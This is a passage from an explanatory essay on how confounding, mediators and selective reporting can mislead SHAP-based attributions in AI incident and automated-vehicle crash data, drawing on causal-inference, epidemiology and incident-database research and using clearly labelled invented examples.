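The causal hierarchy theorem holds that, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions at a higher layer open. Here "almost every" means that if we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. There are no exceptions between the first two layers, which are associations and the effects of interventions. For every causal model, there is another with the same associations but different effects.

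The proof constructs the second model by letting one hidden variable determine everything. Applied to the review log, this gives World C, where a hidden factor has four possible values, with probabilities of 16.5%, 33.5%, 12% and 38%. Each value fixes both whether a task is reviewed and whether it ends in severe harm. Review has no effect in World C, so reviewing every task would leave severe harm at 28.5%. The same log is therefore compatible with review that helps, harms or does nothing.

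The theorem guarantees only that some question about interventions stays open, but worlds A and B show that the effect of review is one such question.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give a medical example. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps these patients and hurts the rest. Doctors prescribe it mostly for a symptom that only resistant patients have. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if no one took it, 40% would. Under the doctors' choices, about 44% survive. The drug lowers survival on average, but banning it would also lower survival, from about 44% to 40%, because the doctors mostly give it to the patients it helps. A company that uses a safeguard only where it works could produce the same pattern. Even a correct estimate of the safeguard's average effect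 would then be a poor guide to whether the company should drop it.

A missing association is no more reliable as evidence about causes. In another of their examples, treatment and recovery are unrelated in the data. The data fit a causal model in which the treatment is useless, but they also fit one in which treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. A SHAP value of zero therefore does not show that a condition is harmless or that a safeguard is useless.

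Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result. Researchers often estimate effects from observational data by combining the data with causal assumptions in the form of a partial causal graph. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums up the need for such assumptions as "no causes in, no causes out". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise say in *Causal Inference* that the field needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

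### What additional columns can reveal about a hidden cause

U cannot be detected from the log's two columns alone. With more columns, statistical tests can sometimes show that a hidden common cause exists. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) demonstrate this in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, using a classifier of simulated images that contain circles, triangles, and horizontal and vertical bars. The classifier's output depends only on the bars. Triangles tend to appear with horizontal bars, so they correlate with the output without affecting it. The researchers then withheld the column for horizontal bars, which made those bars an unrecorded common cause.

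An algorithm called FCI still correctly ruled out an effect of triangles on the output. Circles made triangles more likely but were unrelated to the output. If triangles had affected the output, circles would have been related to it too, through the triangles. FCI therefore inferred that triangles and the output must share a hidden cause.

This is a real but limited exception to the pessimism above. The inference requires an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out two influences cancelling exactly. The treatment example with no association violates this assumption. FCI also needs a column like "circles", which affects the suspected cause and has no other connection to the outcome. Few incident tables are likely to have one. Even with such a column, FCI is better at ruling out a suspected cause than at measuring an effect. It classed the vertical bars only as a possible cause, although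 they did affect the output.

Sani and colleagues also found that adjusting Shapley values for common causes fails if the table lacks a column that the adjustment needs. In their example, the analyst omits one of three features, and the omitted feature influences another. When the influenced feature has its average value, its Shapley value is exactly zero, although the correct value generally isn't zero.

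### Why adding every available field is no cure

Adding more columns in the hope that they cover U can make the attributions more misleading. A column that records a common cause helps, but one that records a mediator makes the problem worse.

Suppose the company now assigns review at random, which removes confounding. Reviewers often restrict the agent to read-only access, so 20% of reviewed tasks run with write access, compared with 80% of unreviewed tasks.

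| Access | Severe harm if reviewed | Severe harm if not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 30% | 35% |
| Read-only | 5% | 10% |
| All tasks | 10% | 30% |

Review lowers severe harm by 20 percentage points. But if the analyst includes write access in the model, review appears to lower it by only 5 points, because the comparison is now between tasks with the same access. The other 15 points are attributed to write access. An analyst who added every field to be safe would conclude that review has little effect.

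Adjusting for a genuine common cause can also make the estimate worse if another is still missing. In *ConfoundingSHAP*, Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) construct an example with two common causes and a treatment that has no effect. Simply comparing treated and untreated cases gives the correct answer, zero, because the two biases cancel. Adjusting for either common cause alone makes the treatment appear to raise the outcome, and adjusting for both brings the estimate back to zero. Exact cancellation is contrived, but partial cancellation is probably common, so an analyst can't assume that adjusting for each additional common cause brings the estimate closer to the truth.

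Even a dataset with all the right columns does not justify interpreting the whole ranking causally. Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, because Table 2 of a medical paper often lists the adjusted result for every variable in a single model. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) explains why readers should not interpret all of these results in the same way.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age affects smoking, both affect the risk of HIV infection, and all three affect stroke. The researcher fits

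log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ HIV + β₂ smoking + β₃ age

If the graph is right, all three coefficients are causal effects, but only β₁, the coefficient for HIV, is a total effect. β₂ is the part of smoking's effect that does not pass through HIV, and β₃ is the part of age's effect that passes through neither smoking nor HIV.

If an unrecorded factor affects both smoking and stroke, the estimate for HIV is still correct, because the factor is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. The estimate for smoking is wrong because the factor confounds it. The estimate for age is also wrong, because smoking is a collider between age and the unrecorded factor, so adjusting for smoking creates an association between them. The researcher still has to adjust for smoking to estimate the effect of HIV correctly.

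The same thing can happen with a SHAP chart. For a linear model like this one, the bars in the marginal version are rescaled coefficients, so the chart is a Table 2 drawn as a graph. An incident table could easily have the same structure as the stroke study, with more capable models getting more hazardous tasks, hazardous tasks getting more review, and capability, hazard and review all affecting harm. The bar for review might then be right, but the bar for hazard would leave out the benefit of the extra review that hazardous tasks receive, and the bar for capability would leave out the harm from taking on more hazardous tasks.

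Westreich and Greenland recommend reporting only the effect the model was built to estimate, or fitting a separate model for each effect. In their original graph, the model for smoking would leave out HIV, and the model for age would contain only age. This advice also applies to more flexible machine learning, because a single model still uses the same set of adjustments for every variable in it. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* makes this point about regression.

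### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that other patients may not reach care as quickly.

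The rule predicted well, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping them alive.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression scored 0.77. The team could have corrected the asthma problem, but decided against using the networks on patients because it worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

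Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on 9,847 of the patients, using 46 features. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same explanation, that these patients got earlier and more aggressive care. They could repair the model by deleting such a term or redrawing its curve, but they warned that its transparency made it tempting to read the curves as causal when they still reflected correlations.

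The 46 features described the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and X-ray, but not the treatment that followed. Treatment was a missing mediator between asthma and survival, whereas U in World A is a missing common cause. If we ask how intensive care affects pneumonia patients, asthma becomes the common cause, because it affects both who gets intensive care and who would die without it. Adding a treatment column might not have solved the problem, because if nearly all asthma patients went to intensive care, there would be few asthma patients treated elsewhere to compare them with.

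An error in an AI incident study may also be harder to notice than the asthma rule, which any doctor could see was absurd. "Human review increases harm" is plausible, since reviewers can be hurried or make operators complacent, so an analyst could easily accept it.

### Common causes to expect in AI incidents

Several factors could plausibly play the part of U in incident records. The examples below are hypothetical.

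| Unrecorded factor | Link to a recorded field | Link to harm | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task hazard | Staff add human review | Raises it | Review is dangerous |
| Model capability | Companies allow the model more autonomy | Lowers it through fewer routine mistakes | Autonomy is safe |
| User population | Distressed users have longer conversations with a chatbot | Raises it | Long conversations cause self-harm |
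| Fear of an accident | A company adds a content filter, which the record mentions, and an approval step, which it doesn't | The approval step lowers it | The filter works |

Any of these conclusions could be true. Long conversations might make distressed users worse, for instance, but the records would look much the same if they did not.

A factor that pushes the recorded field and the harm in the same direction makes the field look more harmful than it is, and one that pushes them in opposite directions makes it look safer. Fear of an accident can have either effect. Companies are most afraid where the risk is high, which makes the filter look worse than it is, but they then add other protections, which make it look better than it is.

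An analyst can leave a cause of harm unrecorded and still block the path it creates between the suspected cause and the harm, often by recording what the decision maker acted on. In the drug example, the doctors decide on the basis of the symptom, so adjusting for the symptom gives the correct survival rates of 25% and 40% without any measurement of natural resistance. In the stroke study, adjusting for smoking likewise keeps the hidden factor from biasing the estimate for HIV. This suggests adding a field to incident records for why a task received a review, filled in when somebody requests the review. That field may be the most useful addition to an incident form, and one of the easiest to collect.

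### What ConfoundingSHAP measures

Brockschmidt and colleagues developed ConfoundingSHAP, which applies Shapley values to confounding. It takes the error that an analyst would make by comparing treated and untreated cases without adjustment, and divides that error among the recorded columns, whereas ordinary SHAP divides up a prediction.

For a set of columns S, the method compares two quantities. One, δ_S, is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated cases that match on the columns in S. The other, τ_S, is the treatment effect for the same cases after adjusting for every recorded column. The remaining bias is

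b_S = δ_S − τ_S

The method averages b_S for many sets and uses the Shapley formula to credit each column with the bias it removes.

If the log in World A had a column for U, the method would correctly attribute all of the bias to U. That bias is +24 percentage points, because the unadjusted difference is +9 and the true effect is −15. Suppose the log records the day of the week instead of U, and the day affects nothing. Adjusting for the day leaves the estimate at +9 points, and the method treats this as the true effect. The estimated confounding is therefore zero, and so is the value assigned to the day. The results would be the same in World B, where there is no confounding.

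By definition, b_S is zero when S contains every recorded column, whatever is missing from the table. In *Confounding SHAP*, a worked example from the Shapley value software library shapiq, four columns have a total bias of 0.80, and the program prints a remaining bias of zero once all four are included. The method assumes that zero from the start, so it is not evidence that the table is complete.

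For recorded columns, the evidence is fairly good. In simulations with 17 columns, Brockschmidt and colleagues found that the five true confounders took the top five places across repeated runs. They also used data on 1,054 patients from a randomised HIV trial. With the real treatments and outcomes, all the columns had values close to zero, as they should when treatment is randomised. When they instead simulated treatments and outcomes that depended on chosen columns, those columns had the largest values. In a third test, on an observational study of a heart procedure in intensive care, a score for severity of illness ranked as a confounder and the patient's ID number did not. That result is plausible, but nobody knows which columns are truly confounders in that study.

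None of these tests could reveal a problem with hidden confounders, because the method had access to every confounder in the simulations and the randomised trial had none. The researchers state that the method assumes no unmeasured confounding, and they warn against using its values to certify that a set of adjustments is sufficient.

ConfoundingSHAP also assumes that every column describes something that came before the treatment, which may not be true of an incident table. In the example where the company assigned review at random and reviewers often restricted the agent's access, the unadjusted difference is −20 points, and the difference after adjusting for write access is −5. ConfoundingSHAP would attribute the −15-point gap to confounding by write access, even though random assignment ruled out confounding. The gap is the part of review's benefit that comes from restricting access.

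The method could still show a team that already has good grounds for its causal graph which fields a shorter incident form must keep. For a factor that nobody recorded, the team would have to assume a limit on its strength, as in sensitivity analysis. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) applies this idea to measures of variable importance and reports upper and lower bounds for each variable instead of a single value.

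## How selective reporting creates false causes

The log in the previous section included every task, even the successful ones. An incident database includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported. Without records of uneventful use for comparison, it cannot show what makes failure likely. Analysts can still compare severe failures with mild ones, but that comparison can also mislead. If the chance of a report depends on both a feature and the severity of the harm, the feature and severity become associated in the database even if the feature has no effect on severity.

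### Why a file of failures cannot show what makes failure likely

Suppose products from famous developers account for 20% of all AI failures. If those products also handle 20% of all tasks, they fail as often per task as other products. If they handle 80% of tasks, they fail one sixteenth as often, and if they handle 5%, nearly five times as often. The incident file is identical in all three cases because it doesn't record exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. The engineers who met before the Challenger launch had a similar gap in their data because they compared only flights with damaged seals.

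Analysts can avoid this problem by predicting only severity, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose human review prevents half of all severe failures and 90% of mild ones, and people report all the rest.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Severe failures | Mild failures | Severe share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Reviewed | 5 | 9 | 36% |

Review halves the number of severe failures, but the failures that happen after review are more than three times as likely to be severe as those that happen without it. A model that predicts the severity of failures would therefore give review a positive SHAP value.

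Road-safety researchers have tried to find a comparison group within crash records. In a responsibility analysis, they compare drivers whose own error led to a crash with drivers who crashed through no fault of their own. They treat the blameless drivers as a random sample of everyone on the road. Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues (2016), in *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology*, asked whether the method works when the records contain only severe crashes. Such records are common because severe crashes are more likely to be recorded.

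Researchers have found that using blameless drivers in crash records to represent all drivers on the road fails for alcohol. Drunk drivers tend to go faster, and speed makes a crash more severe, and so more likely to be recorded, even if somebody else caused it. Blameless drivers in the records are therefore drunk more often than drivers on the road. The method would give a good approximation only if speed had no direct effect on severity. An AI version might compare incidents where the model erred with incidents where only the user did. It would fail in the same way if the suspected cause, such as write access, also made users' own mistakes more harmful.

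### A famous developer that only looks safer

Now suppose we only want to know which failures are severe. In this invented example, 10% of failures are severe whether the developer is famous or obscure, so fame has no effect on severity. Journalists report many failures of famous products, but they rarely report failures of obscure ones unless somebody gets badly hurt.

| Type of failure | Failures | Chance of a report | Reports |
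|---|---|---|---|
| Famous developer, severe | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Famous developer, mild | 1,800 | 50% | 900 |
| Obscure developer, severe | 800 | 60% | 480 |
| Obscure developer, mild | 7,200 | 5% | 360 |

Among the reports, 16.7% of famous developers' failures are severe (180 of 1,080), compared with 57.1% for obscure developers (480 of 840). A perfect model with fame as its only feature would predict exactly these rates. Its average prediction is 34.4%, so the SHAP values are

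- Famous: 0.167 − 0.344 = −0.18
- Obscure: 0.571 − 0.344 = +0.23

The data do not support the conclusion that large safety teams prevent severe harm, or that regulators should concentrate on small companies, though a reader could easily draw either conclusion from them.

In the earlier news coverage example, the analyst could have removed the column for the number of articles. Here the collider is whether an incident was reported. Every incident in the file was reported, so there is no column to remove.

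### How reporting changes the odds ratio

A short derivation gives the exact size of the error. Write r(x, y) for the chance that a failure with feature x and severity y enters the file. Here x is 1 for a famous developer and 0 for an obscure one, and y is 1 for severe harm and 0 for mild harm. The odds of severe harm are the number of severe failures divided by the number of mild ones. Reporting keeps a share r(x, 1) of the severe failures and a share r(x, 0) of the mild ones, so

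odds in the file = true odds × r(x, 1) / r(x, 0)

The true odds are 1 to 9 for both kinds of developer. In the file they become 1/9 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.2 for famous developers and 1/9 × 0.6/0.05 = 1.33 for obscure ones. Dividing the famous odds by the obscure odds gives the odds ratio:

odds ratio in the file = true odds ratio × [r(1, 1) / r(1, 0)] ÷ [r(0, 1) / r(0, 0)]

The factor that multiplies the true odds ratio is calculated like an odds ratio, with the four reporting probabilities in place of counts. In the example, it is (0.9/0.5) ÷ (0.6/0.05) = 0.15. Since the true odds ratio is 1, the odds ratio in the file is also 0.15.

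The factor equals 1 if reporting depends on severity alone, because the two brackets are then the same. It also equals 1 if reporting depends on fame alone, or if fame multiplies the chance of a report by the same amount for severe and mild failures. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. When the logarithm of the selection probability follows a simple model with an interaction between feature and outcome, the error in a logistic regression coefficient equals that interaction. The paper extends the result to models of counts and continuous outcomes. If a model has several features, the error in each feature's coefficient is that feature's interaction with the outcome.

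The result does not extend to ratios of risks or to differences between them. Suppose everyone reports 60% of severe failures and 5% of mild ones, and that 20% of obscure developers' failures are severe, compared with 10% of well-known developers' failures. Among reported failures, the severe shares will be 75% and 57%. The odds ratio is still correct at 0.44, but the gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 18, and a SHAP chart in units of probability would show the larger gap. SHAP software often uses log-odds for boosted decision trees, and in those units a one-feature model would give the right difference between the two groups.

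The direction of the error is often predictable because no probability can exceed 100%. In the example, fame makes a report of a mild failure ten times as likely. It could not do the same for severe failures, which already have a 60% chance of being reported without it. So if severity and some other field both make a report more likely, the field will tend to look protective. *We should be cautious about associations of patient characteristics with COVID-19 outcomes*, from Health Data Research UK, likewise says that in studies of hospital patients, two selection pressures that act in the same direction usually create a negative association.

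### When selected records can still show an effect

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) shows when an analyst can correct for selection bias. The selected records alone are enough to recover the true probability of an outcome for each value of a feature only if the outcome is unrelated to selection among cases with the same value. Otherwise, no method can recover it without further assumptions, however many records there are. A database of news stories will usually fail this condition because severe harm is more likely to be reported.

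Outside data can help correct for selective reporting. Suppose hospitals have 30% of all AI failures and report 80% of them, while other organisations report 10% of theirs, in both cases regardless of severity. Severe harm makes up 5% of failures in hospitals and 20% elsewhere. In the raw incident file, the overall severe share is 8.4%, because most of the reports come from hospitals. But the rates within each group are correct, so the analyst can weight them by the groups' true shares of failures to get the correct overall share, 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%. The 30% used in this calculation must come from outside the incident file.

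For causal effects, the three researchers combine this reweighting with the back-door adjustment from earlier sections:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z, S = 1) P(Z = z), summed over the values z of Z

S = 1 means the record is in the file. The first factor comes from the file and the second from the whole population. In the simplest case, Z contains only variables that X does not affect. Z must then block every back-door path between X and Y and also explain any remaining connection between the outcome and selection. If the file contains only failures, no choice of Z can show what makes failure likely, because every record has the same outcome.

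If reporting depends only on severity, the analyst can recover the true risks by combining the file with one outside number, the share of all failures that are severe.

Randomised experiments do not remove selection bias. A regulator could choose by lottery which products carry a warning label, which would rule out confounding. But if journalists covered mild failures of labelled products more readily than mild failures of unlabelled ones, a database of press reports would make the label seem to reduce the severity of failures. To learn the label's effect, the regulator would have to follow all the products, including those that never made the news.

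### How AI incidents reach the databases

The four reporting probabilities are unknown for AI failures, but researchers know quite a lot about how records get into the databases, and most of it suggests strong selection.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed a March 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database, which collects news articles sent in by volunteers. The copy had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Most submitters had sent in a single report, while a handful had sent in hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. In 2024 *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* thanked 96 submitters by name, who had drawn on about 1,200 websites. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that most of the top contributors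 come from civil society. The database therefore partly reflects what a small group of people read and thought worth submitting. Language probably matters for the same reason, since a story that appeared only in a Vietnamese newspaper needs a submitter who reads Vietnamese.

Companies could fill some of the gaps but rarely do. The database began to record public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then. Without such disclosures, the records often lack technical detail. *Lessons for Editors*, written by people who work on the database, gives the example of automated vehicles. One crash may come from sudden braking and another from a misread stop sign, but the reports often contain nothing to tell them apart. The paper predicts that some information will be missing even under mandatory reporting.

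Editors must also decide what counts as one incident. The database treats the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, as a single incident, while separate crashes of the same car model can each have their own entry. The analysis involves further selection because only some incidents are classified. When the database had more than 750 incidents, one of its two main classification schemes covered 214 of them and the other 188. Annotators using the harm scheme still disagreed after repeated revisions of its definitions. An analyst who needs these fields can use only about a quarter of an already selective database, and must also deal with the disagreement over severity ratings described earlier.

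News coverage also shapes the OECD's monitor. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, retrieved 600 US incidents that the monitor had classified as affecting workers. They were concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation, and Ledford warns that the monitor may over-represent such sectors. The Hollywood strikes, for example, got heavy coverage that had little to do with how much AI harm workers in that industry faced. The monitor also takes each incident's headline and summary from whichever source has the most web traffic, so they depend on how that source framed the story. Some articles about Amazon's discriminatory hiring tool blamed sexist training data, while another wrongly presented the algorithm as better than human judgement.

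The people who use and maintain these data acknowledge the problem. Richards and colleagues say that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, and they mostly use the database to study how companies and governments respond to incidents. MIT tells users of its incident tracker that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable, and advises them to check any pattern with further analysis.

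Coverage is better in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the American aviation regulator. If every kind of event had at least a 90% chance of being reported, the reporting factor would lie between 0.81 and 1.23, so a large odds ratio in the file would have to come mostly from a real association. When reporting rates are low, the factor can take almost any value.

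### Trends that come from attention or new rules

Changes in reporting over time can create a trend in the same way. Suppose 10,000 failures happen every year, 1,000 of them severe. The press becomes more interested in AI in one later year, and a new law requires companies to report severe harm in another.

| Year | Chance of a report, severe | Chance of a report, mild | Reports | Severe share of reports |
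|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 60% | 5% | 1,050 | 57% |
| More press attention | 70% | 20% | 2,500 | 28% |
| New reporting duty | 95% | 5% | 1,400 | 68% |

AI is equally safe in all three years. Press attention more than doubles the number of reports and makes the average incident look milder. The new reporting duty makes incidents look more common and more severe. If an analyst included the year as a column, the model would use it, and the SHAP values for year would reflect changes in reporting.

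New reporting duties are likely to affect real databases. Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The Chinese rule covers illegal content and the European one covers "serious incidents", so datasets collected under them would differ even if the same failures happened in both places. Thresholds in crash-reporting rules can have a similar effect. An analyst comparing years or countries should therefore first find out what people had to report in each.

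Uncertain dates are another source of error. *Lessons for Editors* points out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm entered the Dutch benefits system, or when the harm to the families can be said to have ended. Disinformation campaigns can run for years and change over that time. Analysts must still assign each incident to a year, and their choice can shift the trend.

### A parallel from COVID-19 testing

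In the spring of 2020, many studies of what makes people catch COVID-19 or become severely ill included only people who had been tested. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explains the danger with an example much like that of the famous developer. Until late April, Britain mainly tested front-line health workers, who could get a test even with mild symptoms, and patients who were ill enough for hospital. Among people with a test result, health workers would therefore seem to have milder illness than everyone else, even if heavy exposure to the virus made their illness worse.

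The researchers then looked at who had taken a test in UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers. Only 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had test data. The researchers examined 2,556 characteristics and, after allowing for the number of comparisons, found that 811 (32%) were associated with having a test. These included frailty, medication, air pollution, social and economic status, and genetic ancestry. Any of the 811 could be associated with COVID-19 among the tested participants purely because of who got a test. Selection therefore affected a large share of the variables that researchers wanted to study, though this doesn't prove that any particular finding was false, since nobody knew which untested participants had the virus.

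Such findings can be unstable. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report having COVID-19. In an earlier, smaller version of the data, the odds ratio had been above four. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection differed between these groups. The app's researchers had found that uneven participation was enough to explain the association.

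Griffith and colleagues also calculated how easily selection could make smoking look protective or harmful if it had no effect on infection. They assumed that 27% of the population smoked but only 5% of the sample did, and varied how infection affected a person's chance of entering the sample. In 40% of the settings they tried, smoking appeared to at least double or halve the odds of infection, so a false effect of this size did not require an unusual combination of settings. Some of the settings may be unrealistic, however, so 40% is not the probability that a real study is wrong.

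Griffith and colleagues suggest inverse probability weighting for samples drawn from a larger study. This method gives more weight to people who resemble those missing from the sample. Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that the usual weighting model leaves out the interaction between feature and outcome that causes the bias. If researchers have no data on the missing people, Griffith and colleagues recommend checking how the results change under different assumptions about selection. Users of AI incident databases will usually be limited to this check, because the databases have no data on unreported failures.

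### How large the bias can be

Some epidemiologists reply that this bias is often too small to matter. *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox* examines the finding that obesity seems to protect people who already have a chronic disease. It concludes that selection alone usually produces only small errors, and that selection could reverse a real effect only if the effect were small or an unmeasured factor were so strong that researchers would be unlikely to miss it.

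Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, agree that the bias may be small in many studies but note that it can reverse an effect. Its size depends mostly on how directly the feature and the outcome affect selection. If both affect selection directly, the bias can be as large as confounding bias. If they are connected to selection only through other variables, the bias is typically below 5%, though interactions or very common variables can raise it to between 10% and 25%.

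They also give an upper limit on the bias for a case in between, where the feature affects selection directly and an unrecorded factor affects both selection and the outcome. If that factor doubles both the chance of selection and the risk of the outcome, the risk ratio can be wrong by a factor of at most 1.8. If it quadruples both, the limit is 5.2. If it has no effect on one of them, there is no bias.

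Even a small bias can be misleading in a large dataset. In *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19*, Millard, Fernández-Sanlés and colleagues (2022) used two British health studies as the basis for simulations in which body mass index had no effect on infection. As the odds-ratio rule predicts, there was no bias among tested people when body mass index and infection did not interact in their effect on testing. With interactions that the researchers considered plausible, the odds ratio was about 1.05 in one study and 0.85 in the other, although the true value was 1. The second study was much larger, and its 95% confidence intervals excluded the true value in 97% of the simulations.

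Danish registers cover the whole population, so researchers could use them to measure the error in real data. Zhang, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of potential collider bias in estimating the association between long-term exposure*, compared air pollution with deaths from COVID-19 among 3.7 million people. In the full population, a modest increase in fine particles was associated with a 23% higher death rate. The figure fell to 8% among people with a confirmed infection and 4% among hospital patients. Weighting based on an outside health survey raised these to 19% and 12%, closer to the population figure. For nitrogen dioxide, the same method overcorrected, and the estimate among infected people was about a fifth higher than in the full population. Outside data can help, but an analyst without data on the full population would not have known which correction to trust.

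These medical results are only partly reassuring about AI incidents. Fame and severity probably both affect press coverage directly, and Banack and colleagues expect the largest bias in that situation. News coverage is also probably far more selective than testing was in Denmark, where anyone could get a free test.

Analysts can at least ask how uneven reporting would have to be to explain their result. Suppose the odds of severe harm in a database are half as high for famous developers as for obscure ones. Reporting alone would produce this gap if severe failures were 12 times as likely as mild ones to get reported for obscure developers, but only 6 times as likely for famous ones. Such a difference in reporting is plausible, so the finding is weak evidence that famous developers are safer. If the database showed higher odds of severe harm for famous developers, the finding would deserve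 more attention, because selective reporting usually makes their odds look lower.

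## How to check a published attribution study: two studies of automated-vehicle crashes

A reader can often check an attribution study without access to its data, using the published tables, the rules for reporting incidents and some arithmetic. Two 2026 studies of automated-vehicle crashes are good candidates because the reporting rules for those crashes are public. In both, the researchers trained a model to predict how badly people were hurt and ranked its features by SHAP value. One study pooled crashes that companies had reported under different rules. The other ranked features for a class of injury that its model never identified correctly.

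### Causal language in the first study

*Deciphering the Crash Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how features of a vehicle relate to the severity of its crash. The crashes come from AVOID, a public dataset that combines federal crash reports, California crash reports and news stories. Removing every record with a missing value left 1,278 crashes, 15.3% of which caused a severe injury or a death. The researchers trained LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The trained model's ROC-AUC was 0.797, which means it scored a randomly chosen severe crash higher than a randomly chosen milder one about 80% of the time.

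The feature with the largest SHAP values was operator type, which records whether a consumer or a company's test operator was in charge of the vehicle. Mileage, area of contact, years since the crash and speed before the crash came next.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe their study as observational, state that its associations "do not confirm direct causation", and name software versions, sensor configurations and traffic density as possible confounders. But they write in their conclusions that they adopted SHAP "to study the causality between crash results and vehicle factors". They then suggest that manufacturers improve sensors and control algorithms for crash-prone scenarios, and that authorities limit the level of automation in some environments.

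That last suggestion depends on a causal claim, despite the study's disclaimers. Limiting automation on a type of road would prevent severe injuries only if less automation made that road safer. The dataset has no crashes of ordinary cars for comparison, and the study's table of variables does not include the level of automation. Operator type is the closest substitute, so it matters why it ranked first.

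### Different reporting rules for different vehicles

NHTSA's Standing General Order, the source of the federal reports, distinguishes two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. For both kinds, the order covers a crash only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

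AVOID's data end in March 2023, so the relevant federal rules are the original 2021 order and NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which replaced it that August. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) gives the threshold for driver assistance at that time, and *AVOID* (Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules for the other sources.

| Source | Crashes that enter the dataset |
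|---|---|
| Federal reports, driver assistance | Those with a death, a trip to hospital, a towed vehicle, an air bag deployment or a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist |
| Federal reports, automated driving | Those with any property damage or injury |
| California reports | Those of vehicles under test, with any property damage or injury |
| News stories | Whatever the press or social media covered (52 crashes, 43.8% with a death or an incapacitating injury) |

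A crash that only scrapes a bumper is therefore in the dataset if it involved an automated vehicle being tested, but usually not if it involved a consumer's car with driver assistance.

Companies must also know about a crash before they can report it. NHTSA explains that many cars with driver assistance send little data back to the manufacturer, which may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts the company. Automated vehicles tend to record and transmit much more. The agency warns against assuming that its data represent all crashes.

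Operator type largely shows which of these rules applied. NHTSA's guide to the data defines a consumer as someone who uses a commercially available system and is not working for a manufacturer. The other main categories are commercial and test operators, who may be in the vehicle or remote. A consumer could be using an automated driving system, but in these years vehicles with such systems ran mostly in company fleets.

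NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) kept these thresholds, but NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed both from 16 June 2025. For driver assistance, companies no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed, or just because a pedestrian or cyclist was present but not struck by any vehicle. For automated driving, they no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle ran into theirs and the damage was $1,000 or less.

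The new rule for automated driving could remove many mild crashes from the file. In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, the second of the two studies, 54% of the automated vehicles were stopped or parked just before the crash, so other vehicles probably ran into many of them. If a third of the mild crashes were removed, the share of severe crashes would rise by about half, with no change in safety.

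### How the threshold could put operator type first

As an invented example, suppose 5% of crashes are severe for both test vehicles and consumers' vehicles, and companies report every severe crash. They also report every mild crash of a test vehicle, but only 10% of consumers' mild crashes, because the rest fall below the reporting threshold or the manufacturer never learns of them.

| Per 1,000 crashes | Severe, reported | Mild | Mild, reported | Severe share of reports |
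|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test vehicles | 50 | 950 | 950 | 5% |
| Consumers' vehicles | 50 | 950 | 95 | 34.5% |

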